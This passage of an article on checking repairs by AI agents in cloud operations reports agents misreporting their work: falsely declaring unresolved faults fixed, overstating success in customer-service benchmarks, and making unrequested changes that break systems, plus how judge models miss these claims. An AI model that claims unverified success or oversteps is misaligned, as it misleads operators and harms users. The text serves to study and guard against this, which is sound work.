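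Task difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears among attempts at the same task. In *Incident-Arena*, agents that declared within two minutes passed more often than those that waited at least five minutes on 11 of 12 tasks, by an average of 20 percentage points. However, attempts at the same task can still differ. For example, one agent may have applied the fix later, when more damage had built up, and so had more reason to keep working.

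Further changes are probably part of the explanation. An agent that stays active has more opportunities to break something, as the 38 agents that raised the connection pool too far did. But the 17-point difference between agents that made further changes and those that did not is also partly due to selection, because agents are more likely to change something when the metrics look bad. Even when agents left the fix alone, 30% of trials failed.

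*Incident-Arena* concludes that agents could recover many of these trials by verifying under load and leaving the fix alone. That is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it. A direct test would block randomly chosen agents from making changes for five minutes after their last correct action and compare their results with those of agents that could act freely. Until someone runs this test, the finding is stronger evidence against making unplanned changes than against waiting. A team can allow waiting without unplanned changes by letting the agent read metrics but not change settings during the observation window.

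### More reasoning helps little

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason before acting. Eight of the ten models have five such settings, and their combined results rose only slightly from the lowest setting to the highest.

| Reasoning setting | Passed | Average cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
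| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

The gain was 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to +13.8, so the data are compatible with either no gain or a useful one. The cost more than doubled. On tasks with several faults the gain was 9.7 points, while on tasks with a single fault the pass rate fell by 3.1 points. Muse Spark 1.3, which isn't in the table, was an exception and improved from 23% at the lowest of its six settings to 42% at the highest.

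The effect may be small partly because reasoning can't replace a missing observation. An agent that has never restarted the service doesn't know whether its repair survives a restart, however long it thinks.

### One successful write

In a separate stress test, *Incident-Arena* made a lasting repair impossible by using a program outside the agent's reach that reintroduced a database fault about once a second. The agent had to state in its report whether it had resolved the fault. One configuration of agent and model attempted this version and the normal version 17 times each.

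On the normal version, the agents repaired the fault and reported the repair correctly in all 17 attempts. On the impossible version, they reported in six attempts that the fault remained and in 11 that they had resolved it. In each of those 11, the agent's evidence was a test write to the database that happened to succeed just before the fault returned, so it covered less than a second.

The test covered one configuration on one altered task, and the preprint presents it as a check on its grading, not on agents in general. With 17 attempts, the 95% interval for the rate of false reports runs from about 41% to 83%. Still, an agent could easily have avoided the error by trying a second write a few seconds later, which would have failed unless the agent had repeated its fix in the meantime. Ten writes in quick succession straight after the fix might all have succeeded, so the time the writes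 cover matters more than their number.

### Claims of success in other kinds of work

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies the same kind of error outside cloud operations. It defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the actual state of the system. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, but the database contains none.

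Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents completed 8,146 of 9,876 tasks. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them, or 36%, the agent claimed success. In 753 it admitted failure or passed the customer to a person, and the other 361 were unclear. A manual review of 200 of the automatic labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

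These rates cover only failed tasks. If every successful agent also reported success, about 7% of all success reports were false (616 of 8,762). In *Incident-Arena*, roughly 60% of declarations failed. The rate is much lower here mainly because the customer service tasks were easier and the agents completed 82% of them. An agent's false-success rate on one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate on another.

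The share of failures that agents presented as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning text often contained arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where both the agent and the simulated customer could see and change the system's state, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. Agents may make fewer false claims when a second party can check the result, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

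On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, agents record success or failure in a database. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that had such a record. This figure excludes two agent designs that always record success when they finish, and it comes from models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why a second model may not catch the error

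A common safeguard is to have another language model read the record of the agent's work and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts on tau2-bench, scoring them by the probability that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best score was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it.

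The judges relied heavily on tone, rating attempts that ended in confident language as more complete, whatever had happened in the database. In a small test, Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to sound like successes, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reversed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they tended to take long lists as a sign of success.

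A simple statistical classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on tau2-bench. If a reviewer checked the 10% of attempts that each method ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But half of the attempts the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it works poorly in a new domain without fresh examples. It can help a team choose which repairs to examine, but it can't confirm that a repair worked.

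None of these judges could query the system, so they had to infer from a transcript whether its state had changed. The model that grades diagnoses in SREGym has an easier job, because it compares a written explanation with one known to be right. For repairs, a second model is likely to be more useful if it can take its own readings from the service before it sees the first agent's account. Advani likewise suggests checking the agent's record directly against the system when the stakes are high.

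### What simulated incidents leave out

In these benchmarks, the fault normally stays until the agent removes it. This makes grading possible, but it also means that agents rarely have to determine whether the service recovered by itself. An agent with a perfect score on *Incident-Arena* could still wrongly conclude that its repair caused a recovery.

The benchmarks also reveal little about false failures. *Incident-Arena* compares benchmarks for live systems, and none in its comparison grades an agent on leaving a healthy system alone. Indirect signs of the problem include the agents that kept changing settings after a complete fix, and eight that had repaired the system but ran out of time before declaring it fixed. Neither shows how often an agent would look at a good repair and decide to undo it.

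The largest application in SREGym has 40 separate services, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands, and larger systems produce more coincidences and misleading metrics. The simulated traffic also lacks the changes caused by holidays and sudden news events, which upset a baseline. A test of 180 seconds can't detect a fault that takes hours to return. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so they may check their work more or less carefully than they would in practice.

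Other differences make the benchmarks harder than ordinary work. Their designers choose difficult faults, limit the agent to an hour or less, and give it no colleague to ask and no history of past incidents. Neither SREGym nor *Incident-Arena* reports human results, which would help to show how much of the failure rate is due to the tasks. *Incident-Arena* does say that on a different benchmark, for database repairs, human administrators safely repaired 93% of scenarios and the best automated system 18%.

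Clark and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends increasing an agent's authority only after an evaluation at that level of authority has shown recovery and acceptable side effects. For example, an agent that has proposed restarts well hasn't yet shown that it can carry them out and judge the results.

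A team can collect this evidence from its own service by having the agent record a verdict after every repair and having an engineer or a separate program test the service again a day later. The team then counts how often the two disagree. The later tests have to include repairs that nobody complained about, because a false success could otherwise go unnoticed. If they find no false successes among 60 reported ones, the team can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 5% of the agent's reported successes are false, provided that the agent, the service and the mix of incidents stay roughly the same.

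## What should follow a failed or inconclusive check?

If a check fails or is inconclusive, the agent can wait, measure again, undo its change, try another repair or hand the incident to a person.

| Choice | What favours it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | An early indicator, such as queue length, is improving | The fault continues in the meantime |
| Measure again | Readings are missing, noisy or in conflict | The new readings share the old ones' error |
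| Undo | A guardrail breaks, or the change had no effect | The agent removes a repair that was working |
| Try another repair | The readings point to a different cause | Several changes pile up, and nobody knows what each one did |
| Hand over | The next step is irreversible, or time has run out | The fault continues while an engineer catches up |

An agent should sometimes keep a change that fails its check. Suppose the larger connection pool lowers checkout failures from 10% to 4%. The change still fails the check because the limit is 1%, but 180 fewer requests now fail each minute, and undoing it would probably bring those failures back. The agent should keep the larger pool and look for a second cause. If failures stay at 10% instead, the agent should undo the change, because leaving it in place would complicate every later check.

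After an inconclusive check, the agent can usually leave its change in place as long as the guardrail metrics stay within their limits. It then has to decide whether another observation window is worth the time.

### Is another check worth its cost?

Suppose that a repair works with probability 0.6. A healthy reading, meaning an observation window in which every metric stays within its limits, follows 90% of successful repairs and 20% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the repair worked, given one healthy reading, is

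(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87.

A second healthy reading, if it is independent of the first, raises this to 0.97.

Now suppose that a missed failure costs 100, another window costs 3 and a handover costs 10. After one healthy reading, the agent has three options:

- Close the incident now. The chance of a missed failure is 12.9%, so the expected cost is 12.9.
- Hand over now, at a cost of 10.
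- Check once more, then close if the reading is healthy and hand over if it isn't. The second reading is healthy 81% of the time, and the chance of a missed failure is then 3.2%. The expected cost is 3 + 0.81 × 3.2 + 0.19 × 10, or about 7.5.

Checking once more has the lowest expected cost. If the second reading is healthy, the agent should close the incident, because closing then has an expected cost of 3.2, compared with 4.9 for checking a third window. If the second reading is unhealthy, the probability that the repair worked drops to 0.46 and the agent should hand over the incident. If a missed failure cost only 40, closing after the first healthy reading would have the lowest expected cost instead.

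The calculation also depends on the second reading being independent of the first. If the second sometimes just repeats the first, as it might when both come from overlapping averages, the correlation between the two readings equals the share of repeats.

| Correlation | Probability of success after two healthy readings | Expected cost of checking once more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
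| 0.5 | 0.91 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 15.9 |

When the correlation is above about 0.3, the agent should hand over immediately, because another check isn't worth running. It could also look for a more independent reading, such as the payment provider's record of completed payments.

### How Stratus undoes failed repairs

Stratus, the cloud operations agent that Chen and colleagues built, has a formal rule for when to keep a change and when to undo it. It consists of four agents, and a fixed program decides which of them runs next:

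1. The detection agent notices a failure in the logs, traces and system state.
2. The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Neither of these two agents can change the system.
3. The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out as a series of commands.
4. The undo agent reverses those commands if the repair made things worse.

Stratus defines the severity of a state s as

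μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of violated service agreements, |L| the number of unhealthy servers, and the weights are positive. With weights of 1, 5 and 2, for example, three alerts, one violation and two unhealthy servers give a severity of 12. A total outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in transactions, a term from databases for a group of steps that either all take effect or all get reversed. Stratus records the state before the first command, runs the commands, and compares the severity before and after. It keeps the change if

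μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

and the system has not crashed. Otherwise it calls the undo agent. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression, and illustrate it with examples such as these:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a server | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

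They prove that severity never exceeds its value at detection, b, in any state that exists between transactions. The proof goes step by step. Severity starts at b. Reading the system changes nothing, a transaction that Stratus keeps cannot raise severity, and one that it undoes returns the system to its earlier state. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
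- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- A transaction has a maximum number of commands, which Stratus sets at 20.

To make undo possible, Stratus saves the state of each resource before changing it and puts the record on a stack, from which it takes the newest entry first. If the agent has edited a program's settings twice and then deleted a pod, the undo agent restores the pod, then reverses the second edit, then the first. Stratus refuses irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

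A repair with no effect also satisfies the rule, so keeping a change doesn't mean the repair succeeded. Stratus stops only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. In one case, every pod was running but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus kept investigating, found that the service was running the wrong program file, and corrected it. All 120 requests in the next test succeeded.

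### Does undo help?

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also ran it without undo, so each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, and, in a separate test, with only one attempt.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
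| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

On AIOpsLab, retries helped little without undo. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs, which damage the system further and make the next attempt harder. On ITBench, undo did not change the number of problems solved, largely because a restart is enough to clear the alert in eight of them. Many of the agent's other mistakes there, such as naming a program version that doesn't exist, were easy to notice and correct on the next attempt.

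The evidence for undo therefore comes from six problems on one benchmark. The AIOpsLab result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. When Chen and colleagues raised it, the full version's success rate varied between 33% and 56%. They measured how often each version repaired the system, but not how often it left the system worse than before, so the claim that Stratus does no lasting harm rests on the proof and its assumptions.

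### Where the rule can fail

The proof assumes that severity is known exactly, but an agent can only estimate it from readings. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high, and a repair raises the true severity by one. The rule then keeps this harmful repair a third of the time. Stratus allows up to nine retries, and nine such repairs would raise the severity by about three on average, because the agent compares each result only with the state just before that repair. If it also compared each result with an accurate estimate of the original severity, the rise could not exceed one.

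Counting alerts and violations also hides changes in their severity. If checkout failures rise from 10% to 50%, the service violates the same agreement as before, so |V| stays the same and the rule may keep the change. Alerts can take minutes to fire or clear, so a comparison straight after the last command may miss the effect. The agent could wait through a stabilization window before comparing, but it would have to block other agents' changes during that time, which would delay other repairs.

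The rule allows severity to rise during a transaction, as in the first two examples in the table, but some repairs make metrics worse for a while after the last command. Suppose an agent restarts a database to apply a needed setting. Severity rises from 12 to 15 while the cache refills, and five minutes later it has fallen to 9. If Stratus compares severity immediately after the restart, it will undo a good repair. A repair that needs more than 20 commands has a similar problem if the system is worse halfway through. The agent should state in its plan how much worse each metric may get and for how long, so that the checker can allow for it.

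The guarantee also doesn't cover what users experience during a transaction. When Stratus installed the faulty version in the example, severity doubled to 30 before the undo. The guarantee allows even a total outage if the undo agent can reverse it. The 20-command limit doesn't cap a transaction's duration, since a single command can take minutes.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

Undoing a change can restore a setting without reversing everything that happened while the change was in force. If the agent changes the pool size from 40 back to 20, customers whose payments failed while it was 40 still have no order. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course, distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore.

 

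Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, proposes that every call to an outside service should return the conditions for undoing it, including any deadline. A checker needs this information to plan its observation windows. If a provider lets the agent cancel a change within 15 minutes and each check takes 10 minutes, the agent has to decide after the first check.

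People and other programs can also change the system between the action and the undo. Stratus prevents its own agents from doing this, but not an engineer or an autoscaler. If the agent raises the pool size from 20 to 40 and an engineer then sets it to 30, restoring the saved value of 20 would erase the engineer's change. Before undoing a change, the agent should check that the current value is still the one it wrote.

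Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, classifies actions before an agent can use them:

| Class | How to recover if something goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Repeat the action | Restart a program |
| Reversible | Apply a fixed opposite action | Add three servers, then remove three |
| Compensatable | Follow a recovery step that the plan must include | Divert traffic, then restore it |
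| Irreversible | None | Delete data |

In this design, language-model agents can only propose plans built from seven permitted actions. A small trusted program checks each plan, carries it out, and blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorises them separately. Bindschaedler points out that even a reversible action can do harm before the program reverses it.

The experiments used GPT-4 and counted an action as harmful if it made latency or errors more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. In a test system with injected faults, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven actions caused harm in none of 30 incidents, and in none of 50 when another agent also reviewed each plan. With 50 incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The results do not show how many faults the agents repaired. The restricted agents also can't make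 a repair that needs any other action, unless a team adds that action with its own recovery step.

Few systems can undo actions with outside effects, such as payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that this was the rarest kind of rollback. A failed check afterwards can't reverse such an action, so an agent should check beforehand, for example by trying the action on one customer's record first.

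### When to stop trying

A failed repair is evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, so another repair based on the same diagnosis is less likely to work. Suppose the diagnosis is right 75% of the time, a repair based on a right diagnosis works 80% of the time, and one based on a wrong diagnosis never works. The first attempt has a 60% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 30% chance, and if that also fails, the third has about a 9% chance. If the attempts were independent, each would have a 60% chance, and at least one of the three would succeed 94% of the time. On the checkout service, a ten-minute third attempt would mean 3,000 more failed requests for about a 9% chance of a repair.

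A new diagnosis can improve the chance that another attempt works. Stratus solved nine AIOpsLab problems, but the version limited to a single attempt solved only two, so the other seven seem to have needed more than one. A retry limit should therefore allow few repeats of the same kind of repair, but more attempts when the agent has new evidence for a different cause.

Kubernaut enforces its limits with fixed rules. As well as lengthening the delay after repeated "Inconclusive" outcomes, Kubernaut blocks further attempts after three strikes. Kubernaut's *Remediation Routing* lists further limits:

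- It does not apply the same repair to the same target twice within five minutes.
- After three failed attempts in a row, it blocks new ones for an hour and notifies people.
- After three ineffective repairs in a row within four hours, it asks for a manual review and blocks new attempts for four hours.

The growing delays also prevent an agent from making many changes in quick succession. However, Kubernaut identifies an incident by the program it affects, so a block could also stop it from repairing a new, unrelated fault in the same program. A team that relies on these limits needs someone to respond to the notification.

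Limits for each program don't stop an agent from making one bad repair on each of 100 servers. For this situation, NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a circuit breaker that blocks all new repairs if the software takes too many servers out of service within a short time. Repairs already under way continue, but no new ones can start until a person resets the breaker. The breaker also stops the software from returning recovered servers to service, so a capacity shortage can last longer if engineers respond slowly.

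### Learning from past repairs

An agent can use records of earlier repairs to avoid repeating one that failed. According to Kubernaut's *Investigation Pipeline*, the language model receives detailed records from the last 24 hours and summaries from the last 90 days. Each record includes the repair, its score, and whether the program's configuration has returned to its state before the repair, which suggests that something has reversed the repair.

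Kubernaut also adds warnings to the records. If the same repair has scored lower each time over three or more uses, Kubernaut warns the model that the repair may be treating a symptom. If someone else changed the program during an assessment, Kubernaut warns the model not to count that repair as a failure.

Kubernaut's *Remediation History Feedback Loop* describes a case in which the record of a failed repair seems to have helped. A group of programs had reached the 512 MiB memory quota they shared, so Kubernetes blocked new pods. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose to raise one program's memory limit, while noting that this did not quite fit the problem. The repair failed because the quota still applied. When the alert fired again, the model saw the record of the failure, rejected the same repair and referred the problem to a person.

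Kubernaut attributes the change to the record, but this was a single case without a comparison run. The model's first response already included doubts, and a second run might have produced a different choice even without the record. A team could test the effect by replaying the same incident many times with and without the record.

A false verdict can mislead the agent for as long as it stays in the agent's history. Suppose one repair works 60% of the time and another 30%, and the agent records a success after a single healthy reading. With the error rates from the earlier example, the recorded success rates will be 62% and 41%, and a useless repair will have a recorded rate of 20%. These errors make weak repairs look better than they are and narrow the gap between weak and strong ones.

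The error also affects later checks. For the repair that works 30% of the time, one healthy reading should raise the probability of success to 66%. An agent that starts from the recorded 41% will calculate 76%. It may then close incidents too early and record more false successes. If a team knows its check's error rates, it can estimate the true success rate as

(recorded rate − 0.2) / 0.7.

For a recorded rate of 41%, this gives 30%. The team can estimate the error rates by retesting a sample of closed incidents later.

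Studies of agents in other fields have found similar effects. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent that stored its own past decisions. Whichever method was used to choose what to store, the agent did worse with its own decisions in the records than with correct ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing an old error from reproducing it, which happens when the error influences the agent's behaviour and the agent then writes it into a new general lesson. Deleting the original record would not remove that lesson. A repair agent should therefore store the readings behind each verdict and note which earlier records influenced each decision. If the fault returns, engineers can then correct the verdict and find the later decisions that relied on it.

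A single score can also mislead when the verdict is correct. In one of Kubernaut's examples, a memory increase scored 0.60 although the alert never cleared. The documentation treats it as the most effective of three repairs. Under Kubernaut's weights, a repair can score up to 0.65 with the alert still firing, so the model needs the alert's state as input as well as the score.

### Who should decide?

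In benchmark tests, agents often declared failed repairs complete, so the agent that made a repair should not be the only one to decide whether to close the incident. Kubernaut also warns that different language models may make different decisions about when to hand over an incident, even with the same history. A team can make handovers more predictable by setting the deadline, the number of attempts and the conditions for undoing the repair in a separate program that the agent cannot change.

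Fixed rules can fail in situations that their designers did not foresee. A rule might undo a database restart because latency has risen, even though the agent has correctly attributed the rise to the cache refilling. The agent could instead explain the readings and propose the next step, while the separate program enforces the limits. For example, the agent could request a longer observation window, but the program would grant it only if the guardrails held and the deadline had not passed.

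An engineer should choose what the agent does next if that step is irreversible or would extend a deadline, or if the readings support two different explanations. Kubernaut's default policy goes further and requires a person's approval for every repair in production.

The separate program can fail too, so it needs a safe default. If Kubernaut's assessment does not finish within 30 minutes, the orchestrator closes the request with the outcome "VerificationTimedOut". This distinguishes the unverified repair from those recorded as "Remediated", but someone still has to check the service.

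### What a handover should contain

An engineer who takes over needs to know what the agent has changed and what it has observed, separately from what it believes. For the checkout service, a handover might read as follows:

- Action: at 14:00, the agent raised the connection pool from 20 to 40 on all ten copies. A readback at 14:02 confirmed the change.
- Expected effect: failed checkouts would fall from 10% to below 1% by 14:10.
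- Readings: failures averaged 4% from 14:02 to 14:10 and 4% again from 14:10 to 14:18. No requests are waiting for a connection. The database has 390 open connections, and the guardrail is 450.
- Current state: the larger pool is still in place, and the agent has made no other changes. Setting the value back to 20 would undo it, but failures might return to 10%.
- Uncertain: the remaining failures may come from one payment provider. The agent has no readings broken down by provider, and has not ruled out that the improvement had another cause.

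Given the last item, the engineer's obvious next step is to count failures by provider. If the handover contained only "pool enlarged, errors reduced, provider fault suspected", the engineer would have to find out whether the change was still active and how much evidence supported the suspicion.

The agent should also stop making changes once the engineer accepts the incident. Otherwise the two may undo each other's work, and neither can tell from the metrics which change had an effect. The agent can keep reading the metrics, and the engineer can allow it to make changes again.
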